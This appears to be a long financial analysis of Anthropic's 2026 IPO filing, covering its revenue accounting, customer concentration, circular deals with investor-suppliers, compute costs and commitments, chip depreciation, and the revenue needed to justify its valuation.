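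Sources disagree about how much Anthropic's accounting raises its reported revenue. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic was overstating its $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. Gizmodo noted that subtracting this would put Anthropic at $22 billion, just below OpenAI's $24 billion. In September, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net accounting would lower its revenue by only 6–10%. Neither source was neutral. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observed that run rates are easy to attack because private companies don't explain how they calculate them.

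Simple arithmetic can test the two claims. The reduction equals the share of sales made through cloud providers multiplied by the providers' cut. If the cut is 20%, a reduction of 6–10% means that 30–50% of sales go through them, which is plausible. Dresser's $8 billion is 27% of the run rate, which is more than a 20% cut could produce even if every sale went through a cloud provider.

Dresser could still be right if the providers keep much more than 20%, but Anthropic's accounts make that unlikely. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Its adjusted costs were $14.7 billion, including $8.9 billion for compute. If cloud providers had kept 27% of revenue, or $4.3 billion, only $1.4 billion would have been left for six months of all other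 costs, including salaries and marketing, at a company with 5,300 staff. If they had kept 10%, a more plausible $4.1 billion would have been left.

The accounting difference probably doesn't change which company was cheaper relative to sales. At the IPO price, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was about 19 times its run rate, while OpenAI's private valuation was 25 times its own. Reducing Anthropic's run rate by 6–10% raises its multiple to 20 or 21. Dresser's correction would raise it to 25 or 26, about the same as OpenAI's.

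### Metered sales and signed contracts

However a company counts its revenue, that revenue is worth more to shareholders if customers are bound to keep paying, and few of Anthropic's customers are. In the first nine months of 2026, metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. According to the prospectus, contracts often let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

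Companies disclose the contracted part of their future sales as "remaining performance obligations", which combine money customers have paid in advance with amounts they have committed to under non-cancellable contracts (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). Anthropic's total was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The total had risen 28% since June, but quarterly revenue rose 47%, so contracts now cover a smaller share of sales. Anthropic's costs are much firmer than its revenue, since it has committed to paying about five times the $13.8 billion for compute over the next twelve months.

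Anthropic has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in return for cheaper tokens. If that works, revenue will become more predictable, but Anthropic will earn less per token. Under usage-based pricing, unlike a fixed fee per employee, a customer that finds new uses for Claude starts paying more right away, without renegotiating a contract. Much of the growth in 2026 came this way, but spending can fall just as quickly.

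### Who the customers are

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. They spent an average of about $1.7 billion each, so losing one would hurt. But Anthropic seems to be growing less dependent on them. Their share of revenue was 21% in the third quarter, so it must have been close to 30% in the first half to average 25% over the nine months.

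Damodaran counted 1,900 businesses in the prospectus that spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September. They spent an average of $2.2 million each and accounted for 74% of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent around $230 each, roughly the price of a $20 monthly subscription for a year.

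Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This is what the customers a company had a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then. At 100%, increases in spending exactly offset cuts and departures. In June, before the accounts were public, Rolfes (2026) had put the figure at 140% in *Anthropic* and treated that as a sign of high quality.

The 900% figure means that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's total revenue had grown about twelvefold. If the 900% figure covers all customers and a similar period, those who were already buying a year earlier supply about three-quarters of current revenue.

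Net revenue retention can be high even when most customers have left. Suppose a company has ten customers who each spend $10. Nine leave, and the tenth raises its spending to $900. Net revenue retention is 900%, while gross retention, which counts departures and spending cuts but ignores increases, is 10%. Rolfes noted another distortion. Under gross accounting, a customer's spending can stay the same while Anthropic keeps less of it because cloud providers take a larger share.

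The figure is also high because these customers spent little in 2025, when many were only trying the product. Damodaran doubted that their loyalty had been fully tested, since businesses may cut back on AI agents in a recession and Anthropic has not been through one at its current size.

Anthropic would lose some of its revenue if it banned customers who break its rules. It estimated that customers who violate its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

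### When the supplier is also the investor

Critics of AI valuations often point to circular money flows, in which a supplier invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is among the best documented examples, because Amazon is a listed company and must disclose its side.

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon under a deal that reporters valued at nearly $100 billion, much of it based on Trainium, a chip Amazon designs. Amazon also offered Anthropic a line of credit explicitly tied to this capacity, with more credit becoming available as Amazon delivers more of it. Amazon resells Claude through its cloud service and keeps a share of each sale.

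The investment has also raised Amazon's reported profit. When investors in a new funding round pay more for Anthropic, Amazon marks up its own stake and reports a gain without selling any shares. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that such gains added $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from Anthropic shares. According to Rijo, in one quarter of that half-year Amazon made more from its Anthropic stake than from its advertising business.

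Google, too, is an investor, supplier and reseller. It also designs chips that Anthropic leases through a separate financing company, which has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Broadcom called the beneficiary only "a customer" in its securities filing but named Anthropic in its press release.

OpenAI's closest equivalent arrangement is with Microsoft, its investor and largest supplier of compute. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank, also bought $1.17 billion of OpenAI's services, or 9% of its revenue.

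### Does circular money inflate demand?

Critics object that these deals make demand look larger than it is. Rolfes estimated in June that Amazon and Google, both major shareholders in Anthropic, might account for 15–30% of its revenue. If either cut its support, Anthropic could also lose a large source of sales.

When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's computing, the payment adds to Amazon's revenue but not to Anthropic's. This arrangement therefore exaggerates the supplier's sales more than the AI company's. Investors directly inflate Anthropic's revenue only if they, or companies they fund, buy Claude when they otherwise wouldn't. OpenAI received 9% of its revenue from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. Those sales could be inflated in this way, though both companies may well have wanted the service anyway.

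Investment can also inflate demand indirectly, by letting the AI company sell below cost. By its own figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, counting both research and serving customers. Investors, including the suppliers, paid the difference. By the third quarter of 2026 the figure had fallen to 58 cents, so revenue from customers more than covered the compute. The criticism therefore applies much more to Anthropic's business in 2025 than in 2026.

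Amazon's notes were also too small to explain most of Anthropic's revenue, even if Anthropic had turned all of that money into sales. They totalled $8.0 billion over more than two years, less than a quarter of the $33.2 billion of revenue that Anthropic recognised in the first nine months of 2026. Rolfes, who raised the concern, accepted that investors' purchases could not explain why more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year.

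The prospectus says no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, so Amazon's and Google's purchases for their own use cannot have exceeded 20% combined. The top of Rolfes's range is therefore too high. A larger share of revenue may pass through their clouds, but most of that money comes from businesses that use Claude, and Amazon or Google only collects it.

The outlook is less reassuring, because Anthropic's suppliers are building data centres under contracts that it can honour only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money. At the IPO, seven technology companies bought $26.0 billion of its non-voting shares, a class that Anthropic says mostly belongs to "strategic business partners". If Anthropic spends this money on those companies' chips and data centres, their sales will rise by the same amount before any new customer has bought anything.

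To determine how much demand is circular, investors would need to know how much Amazon and Google use Claude themselves, separately from what they resell. They would also need to know how much revenue comes from start-ups funded by venture capital, because that spending could stop when the funding runs out, even if the start-ups like the product. Finally, they would need to know whether any supplier's investment was conditional on purchases, or whether any customer bought Claude in return for an investment.

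The best test of demand would be whether customers keep buying at prices that cover Anthropic's costs after its suppliers stop investing in it. If Anthropic has to raise prices sharply and usage collapses, those suppliers had been paying for part of the demand. Some evidence should come sooner, in Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company. The auditor will have to identify the parts of the accounts that were hardest to check, which a prospectus doesn't require, and Cape Fear Advisors expects revenue recognition to be among them.

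## What does the revenue cost to earn?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. It spent 58 cents of that on compute, which it uses to train models and run them for customers.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | 100% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.86 billion | 58% |
| Staff, including $1.07 billion of share-based pay | $1.71 billion | 10% |
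| Matching employees' donations to charity | $1.96 billion | 12% |
| Everything else | about $4.0 billion | 24% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | 3% |

The staff figure comes from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), and the last cost is what remains after subtracting the others. Staff costs rose three and a half times from $489 million a year earlier, while revenue rose twelvefold.

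"Everything else" includes marketing and the cut that cloud providers take when they resell Claude. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the company doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complained about this in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of that $4.0 billion depends on sales.

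### Is training an investment or upkeep?

The compute figure combines the cost of running a model, which rises with every token customers use, and the cost of training it, which is the same however many customers use it.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of providing the service, which excludes training. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. That implies direct costs of about 56% of revenue, but all of Anthropic's compute, including research, cost only 48% of revenue. Unless other direct costs were large, PitchBook's estimate was too low.

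A company with a good gross margin can still lose money, because it also has to pay for its next model. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion, spends $4 billion running its models and $2 billion on staff and marketing, and spends another $5 billion training a new model. It loses $1 billion. But if the new model will bring in money for five years, it is reasonable to charge only a fifth of the training cost, or $1 billion, to each year. The company then made a profit of $3 billion, before subtracting this year's share of the training costs for earlier models.

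If rivals will make the model obsolete within a year, the whole $5 billion spent on training is an expense of that year, and the loss is real. Training is then more like restocking a shop than opening a second branch. US accounting rules generally require the cautious treatment, which is to record research as an expense immediately.

Training is upkeep to the extent that revenue would fall if the company stopped doing it. Anthropic attributes its growth to new models and products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Both suggest that most of the training budget is upkeep, at least while competitors keep releasing better models. Some of it is still investment, because a company growing this fast is training models for a much larger business than it has today. An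 investor who leaves training out of the costs is assuming that the competition to release better models will end and that the company will keep its customers when it does.

### Anthropic's margins, quarter by quarter

Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to about $1.48 in the third quarter of that year, and it was still near that level at year-end. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew more than fivefold while compute costs grew less than twofold.

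| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute | about $3.3 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | about 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | about −$0.6 billion | $2.24 billion | $2.46 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −13% | 19% | 15% |

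The first column is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The adjusted profits for the other two quarters are from Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

The improvement reversed in the third quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributes this to demand exceeding the capacity it had reserved. To fill the gap, it rented $5.0 billion of capacity at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

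To explain the whole dip, short-term capacity would have to cost roughly 50% more than long-term capacity. Anthropic would have had to spend about $1.7 billion less to keep compute at 48% of revenue, which would have reduced the cost of its short-term capacity from $5.0 billion to $3.3 billion. A premium of that size is possible in a shortage, but price cuts and discounts also contributed to the dip. TechCrunch, which Dina cites, thought the dip was probably temporary, because Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open.

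Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out two costs, share-based pay and donation matching. Including both brings the third-quarter margin to −3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Share-based pay is a normal cost of running the company, since employees would want cash if they didn't get shares, but the donation matching has little to do with what Claude costs to provide. Counting the share-based pay but not the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. All three versions count training compute as a cost, so Anthropic's adjusted figure is stricter than it could have been.

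Anthropic's cash flow looked better than its profit. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company generated $3.93 billion in cash from operations in the first half of 2026 and spent only $482 million on property and equipment. That spending was low because Anthropic rents nearly all its computing capacity.

### Why the net loss was $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.04 billion, about three times its revenue. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from convertible notes.

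Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, of which $21.9 billion was a paper expense from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $100, with the right to convert the loan into ten shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $30, the loan is worth $300 to the investor. A company that carries such notes at their current value must then show a debt of $300 and record the extra $200 as an expense, even though it has paid nothing. The loss therefore grows when investors become more optimistic about the company.

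This also explains why Damodaran puts the first half's operating loss at a little over $8 billion, when the accounts show $693 million. His figure seems to be the net loss without the $72 billion charge for conversion rights, but most of what remains wasn't an operating cost either.

The notes do cost shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, but the fully diluted valuation already counts the shares that the notes turn into. An investor who used that valuation and also treated the $104 billion as money lost would be counting the same cost twice. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

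### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The larger financial risk is in payments that have yet to reach the accounts. At the start of November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and the buildings and power it needs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the timetable:

| When the payments fall due | Amount |
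|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $378 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion |

The total excludes contracts worth a further $150–175 billion, because they don't fix a dollar amount and Anthropic will pay as suppliers deliver the capacity. Eight days later, an amendment raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion. The press had reported lower totals when the prospectus first came out. Kahn, for example, counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with chip leases.

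About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is not firm, because the contracts can be ended or begin only if a condition is met, such as the supplier finding the money to build. That leaves about $682 billion. Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it sits idle. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone on these terms, though Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

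Anthropic has little room to cancel in the first year, since only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion is in less firm contracts. SpaceX is the most flexible large supplier, and its capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end SpaceX's two contracts with 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The $69.8 billion seems to include SpaceX only up to the earliest exit dates, because subtracting the less firm contracts and $45.8 billion for longer-term suppliers leaves about $20 billion, or six to seven months of SpaceX's fees. If Anthropic keeps the SpaceX capacity all year, its bill will be well above $70 billion.

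SpaceX could also use that right to cancel, and Anthropic could then lose SpaceX's computers before their replacements exist. Nearly all of the capacity in the conditional contracts is due after September 2027, and some of it depends on smaller suppliers that still have to borrow money.

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for its chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A billion dollars of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. While these notes build up, Anthropic's cash flow will make the business look better than it is, because it will exclude the rent covered by the notes.

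Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei's answer was to plan around a low forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. This rule is sensible if the forecasts are good. Anthropic's revenue has so far exceeded most outsiders' expectations, but that is little evidence of how accurate the company's own pessimistic forecasts are.

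### What happens if revenue is 30% below plan

A hypothetical company that plans for revenue of $100 billion and a profit of $15 billion illustrates the danger of fixed payments. Its margin and its share of spending on compute are close to Anthropic's adjusted figures for the third quarter. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Plan | Revenue 30% lower, compute fixed | Revenue 30% lower, compute falls too |
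|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Compute | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| Costs that move with sales | 15 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Staff and other fixed costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit | 15 | −10.5 | 7.5 |

With flexible compute, the shortfall halves the profit. With fixed payments, the company loses $10.5 billion. The shortfall that wipes out the profit entirely is

planned profit ÷ (planned revenue − costs that move with sales)

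which here is 15 ÷ 85, or about 18%. The effect works the other way too. If revenue came in 30% above plan and the company had enough capacity to serve it, profit would rise from $15 billion to $40.5 billion.

A company can miss its revenue plan by 30% while growing very fast. One that planned to triple its revenue but only doubled it would fall 33% short. Customers and journalists would think it was booming, even as it reported a large loss.

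In practice, a revenue shortfall would do somewhat less harm than the table shows, because a company that needs less capacity for customers can use the spare chips for research, resell them, or put off signing new contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to move work between different chips and cloud providers, which makes spare capacity easier to use. But none of this brings back the lost revenue, and idle chips would be hard to resell if the whole industry had ordered too many.

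Cape Fear Advisors calculated two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months in which the $69.8 billion is due, ending in September 2027. If growth continued at the third quarter's pace, revenue would be $193.6 billion and the payments would equal 36% of it. On the slow path, revenue would be $81.7 billion and the payments would equal 85% of it, leaving too little for everything else. The slow path is pessimistic, because Anthropic's run rate had already reached about $81 billion by the end of October. The payments due in a year also don't exactly match that year's expenses.

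Even on the slow path, Anthropic could meet its commitments for several years, but the money would not last until 2030. It had $131 billion on hand and received $117.6 billion from the IPO and the private sale alongside it, for a total of almost $250 billion. A bad year would probably cost shareholders a lot of money without bankrupting the company. Lenders seem more worried about the longer term. Broadcom agreed to absorb the losses if Anthropic defaults on a $63 billion chip lease that starts in 2027, which suggests that Anthropic's promise alone was not enough for lenders.

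### What the other companies lose

OpenAI's costs exceed its revenue by much more. Its leaked accounts for 2025 show an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, and a net loss of $60.4 billion. As with Anthropic, most of the net loss came from outside the operating business.

OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its annualised revenue reached $50 billion, but it earned less than a quarter of that over the three months because revenue was still growing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that annualised revenue grew more than 70% during the quarter. If that growth was steady, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and lost around $1.40 for each dollar of revenue.

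| Company | Period | Revenue | Loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.57 billion (operating) | $0.03 |
| OpenAI | Q3 2026 | about $10 billion | $13.5 billion (operating) | about $1.40 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $53 million | $186 million (adjusted) | $3.50 |
| Zhipu | January–June 2025 | $27 million | $330 million (net) | $12 |
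| xAI | Q3 2025 | $107 million | $1.46 billion (net) | $14 |

The figures cover different periods and different kinds of loss, so only large differences between companies are meaningful. The MiniMax and Zhipu figures come from their Hong Kong prospectuses. MiniMax's net loss was $512 million, but much of that came from revaluing shares with special rights, the same kind of charge that inflated Anthropic's loss. The xAI figures come from accounts that Bloomberg reported before SpaceX bought the company.

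The smallest companies lose the most per dollar of revenue because they have to pay for training before they have many customers. Anthropic was in a similar position when it was smaller, so a large loss relative to revenue doesn't show that a company will fail. Small size is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's losses, since its revenue is in the same range as Anthropic's. OpenAI serves many people who pay nothing, and its spending may lead to future growth, but outsiders can't check how much of the spending does.

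OpenAI also expects to keep burning cash, up to $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital's account of reporting by The Information. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $35 billion and $105 billion for those years, so its cash burn would fall from about $1.29 to $0.38 per dollar of revenue. Nearly all of that improvement depends on revenue tripling. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI has not published a schedule like Anthropic's, so it is unclear how much of that was binding or how much has changed since.

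SpaceX's AI business is no longer comparable with xAI in 2025, because it now earns much of its money by renting out computers. One customer paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Bloomberg had identified the customer as Anthropic. If all of the money was for compute, it was about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. Whether this business is profitable depends heavily on how long the computers last.

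### How long do AI chips keep their value?

A company that buys chips spreads their price over the years it expects to use them, recording part of it as a cost each year. Accountants call this depreciation. Suppose a data-centre owner buys $12 billion of chips and earns $3 billion a year from them after electricity and other running costs. If it assumes the chips will last six years, depreciation is $2 billion a year and it reports an annual profit of $1 billion. If it assumes three years, depreciation is $4 billion a year and it reports an annual loss of $1 billion.

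Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were overestimating how long their chips would last. Nvidia releases a better chip roughly every year, and Burry thought a useful life of two to three years was realistic. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long, and that chips from 2020 were still heavily used.

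Estimates of how long AI chips last differ partly because people mean different things by it. A chip can work for six years but lose most of its earning power after three if newer chips do the same job with much less electricity. The companies also disagree. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

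Anthropic's third quarter supports the longer estimates of chip life, at least for now. When a customer pays a premium for short-term capacity, owners of older chips can rent them out at good prices. But this evidence comes from a shortage, and if the industry builds more capacity than customers need, the oldest and least efficient chips will lose value first. Several years of reported profits may then turn out to have been too high.

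Because Anthropic mostly rents its chips, their depreciation shows up in its suppliers' accounts, but Anthropic still bears some of the risk. Its plan to equip dedicated data centres, which it calls Anthropic Direct, involves $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases. If those chips are out of date after three years, Anthropic will have to keep paying for them for two more, while a competitor that waited can rent better ones. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years. To use that power for the whole term, Anthropic would have to fill the same buildings with new chips about three more times, and most of that cost isn't yet in any contract.

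## How large must revenue and profit become to justify the price?

For investors who buy at the offer price to earn 10% a year, Anthropic's revenue must reach about $700 billion in 2035, assuming a net profit margin of 25%. That is about ten times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. With a 15% margin, it would need about $1.2 trillion. These figures come from reverse valuation, which starts with a company's current price and calculates the revenue and profit needed to justify it.

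### From the share price to the revenue

A buyer who wants 10% a year needs $100 to grow to $236 in nine years. Anthropic will probably reinvest its cash instead of paying dividends, so all of that growth has to come from the share price. The company as a whole has to grow even more, because it will keep issuing new shares. If it adds 2% a year, its total value has to rise by a further 20% over nine years for each share to reach the same price. Dividing that total by the price-to-earnings ratio gives the profit the company needs, and dividing the profit by the net margin gives the revenue:

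required revenue in year T = V × (1 + r)^T × (1 + d)^T ÷ (m × PE)

Here V is today's valuation, r the yearly return the buyer wants, d the yearly increase in the number of shares, m the net margin in year T, and PE the price-to-earnings ratio investors will pay that year.

V should be the fully diluted valuation. Reuters' figure of $1.7 trillion at $91.24 a share implies about 18.6 billion shares, which are worth $1.55 trillion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic had about 16.94 billion fully diluted shares before the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). Adding the roughly 1.4 billion shares it sold in the offering gives a value of $1.52 trillion at the same price.

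| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company in late 2035 | $1.55 trillion × 1.10⁹ × 1.02⁹ | $4.37 trillion |
| Yearly profit, at 25 times earnings | ÷ 25 | $175 billion |
| Revenue, at a 25% net margin | ÷ 0.25 | $699 billion |
| Revenue, at a 15% net margin | ÷ 0.15 | $1,165 billion |

Amazon and Walmart, the two largest companies by revenue, each took in roughly $700 billion in their last full financial year. That is nearly twice Alphabet's revenue and more than three times the $215 billion that Tunguz gave for Nvidia in early 2026. Anthropic would have to sell as much as Walmart and keep 25 cents of each dollar as profit, compared with Walmart's three cents or so. Its profit would be about 40% higher than Alphabet's in the year to September 2025.

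Revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. It would have to grow 30% a year for nine years to reach $700 billion, or 37% a year to reach $1.2 trillion.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows the revenue Anthropic would need in 2035 with the same 25% margin and 2% dilution but different values for the other two inputs.

| Return the buyer wants | PE of 20 | PE of 25 | PE of 30 |
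|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $740 billion | $590 billion | $490 billion |
| 10% | $870 billion | $700 billion | $580 billion |
| 12% | $1,030 billion | $820 billion | $680 billion |
| 15% | $1,300 billion | $1,040 billion | $870 billion |

Using a price-to-earnings ratio of 25 means assuming that Anthropic will still have a lot of growth ahead of it in 2035, even though the ratio is lower than the 31 that investors paid for Alphabet at the end of 2025, or the 34 they paid for Microsoft. If a company pays out all its profit, and that profit grows at a rate g for ever, a buyer who wants a return of r can pay 1 ÷ (r − g) times next year's profit. With a return of 10% and growth of 3%, that is 14 times. For buyers in 2035 to pay 25 times, profit has to grow by 6% a year for ever, or they have to accept a return of less than 10%. At 14 times earnings instead of 25, the revenue Anthropic needs rises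 from $700 billion to $1.25 trillion.

The margin matters just as much, and no one yet knows what margin a mature frontier AI company will earn. R&D World took the 5.1% operating margin that Anthropic had projected for the second quarter, applied it to a run rate of $120 billion, and found that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 325 times operating profit. In the formula above, a 5.1% margin would raise the required revenue to $3.4 trillion. Anthropic beat that projection, but its margin is still well below the level needed to justify the offer price.

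Dilution and cash make less difference. With no new shares, Anthropic would need $585 billion. Its share-based pay in the third quarter, annualized, was about 0.3% of its value, so a 2% dilution rate leaves room to sell new shares to pay for compute. The formula also assumes that the company will spend the nearly $250 billion of cash it held after the IPO on growth. If it never needed that money, buyers would in effect have paid $1.3 trillion for the business, and the requirement would fall by about a sixth.

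These calculations don't show how likely any outcome is. An investor who is nearly certain that Anthropic will reach $700 billion will get the same number from the formula as one who puts the chance at one in twenty. The formula also tests one outcome at a time, while the value of a share depends on every possible outcome, including a few that could be far better.

Reverse valuation is easier to check than ordinary valuation. Phalippou contrasts public-market models, which estimate a company's true worth from cash flows decades away, with the method private equity firms use. A private equity buyer writes a business plan, sets a holding period, and calculates the highest price that still gives the target return. Others can later check the investment against the plan. Reverse valuation is closer to this method, because anyone can compare Anthropic's accounts in 2028 or 2030 with the revenue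 and profit that the price required by then.

### The forecast that bankers used

Before the IPO, bankers mostly relied on Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2028, two years away. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) put that forecast at $190 billion to $200 billion, citing two people familiar with the company's finances. Bankers and investors were multiplying such forecasts by an enterprise-value multiple. They don't usually look that far ahead, though backers of the chip company Cerebras had also cited 2028 revenue before its 2026 IPO, and SpaceX's projections ran to 2029.

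The multiple was supposed to come from similar listed companies. Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times. Those multiples can't be applied to a 2028 forecast, because the three companies' own multiples would also be lower if they were based on 2028 revenue. Multiplying Anthropic's forecast 2028 revenue of $195 billion by 41.6 would value the company at $8 trillion. ION Analytics calculated that the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion was 10 times the 2028 forecast. David Merkel, an investor quoted in Euronext's version of the Reuters story, thought that Anthropic could get $2 trillion but wondered "if it would stay there over time".

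Even if Anthropic meets its forecast, the offer price is justified only if investors at the end of 2028 expect several more years of fast growth. With the same 10% return and 2% dilution, the company would have to be worth about $1.95 trillion at that point, or 10 times its forecast revenue. That is 40 times earnings at a 25% net margin and 67 times at 15%. From $195 billion in 2028, revenue would have to grow by 20% a year to reach $700 billion in 2035, or by 29% a year to reach $1.2 trillion.

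The forecast may be too low. In January 2026 Coatue, an investment firm that owns Anthropic shares, predicted that Anthropic's revenue would be about $18 billion in 2026 and $200 billion by 2031, according to Telugu Times' *Claude AI*. But Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and by August it was projecting $200 billion by 2028, three years earlier than Coatue had.

Analysts have been cautious too. Citizens, a US bank, forecast revenue of $52.5 billion for 2026 and $137 billion for 2027, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). The 2026 forecast leaves $19.3 billion for the last quarter, slightly less than the roughly $20 billion Anthropic would take in if its revenue had stopped growing at the end of October. If Anthropic reaches $137 billion in 2027, it would need to grow only about 40% the next year to meet its own 2028 forecast.

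### PitchBook's test of the $965 billion valuation

In June, Rolfes at PitchBook estimated how much free cash flow Anthropic would need in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation private investors gave it in May. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and capital spending. He assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that cash flow grows by only 3% a year after 2030. Under those assumptions, Anthropic would be worth about 11 times its annual cash flow in 2030. For investors to earn 12% a year until then, that cash flow would have to be $120 billion to $135 billion.

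Rolfes expected a company with gross margins of 40–50% to turn 30–35% of its revenue into free cash flow. That puts the revenue requirement at $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, or growth of 62–73% a year from a base of $50 billion. He also published three scenarios:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Free cash flow margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
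| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

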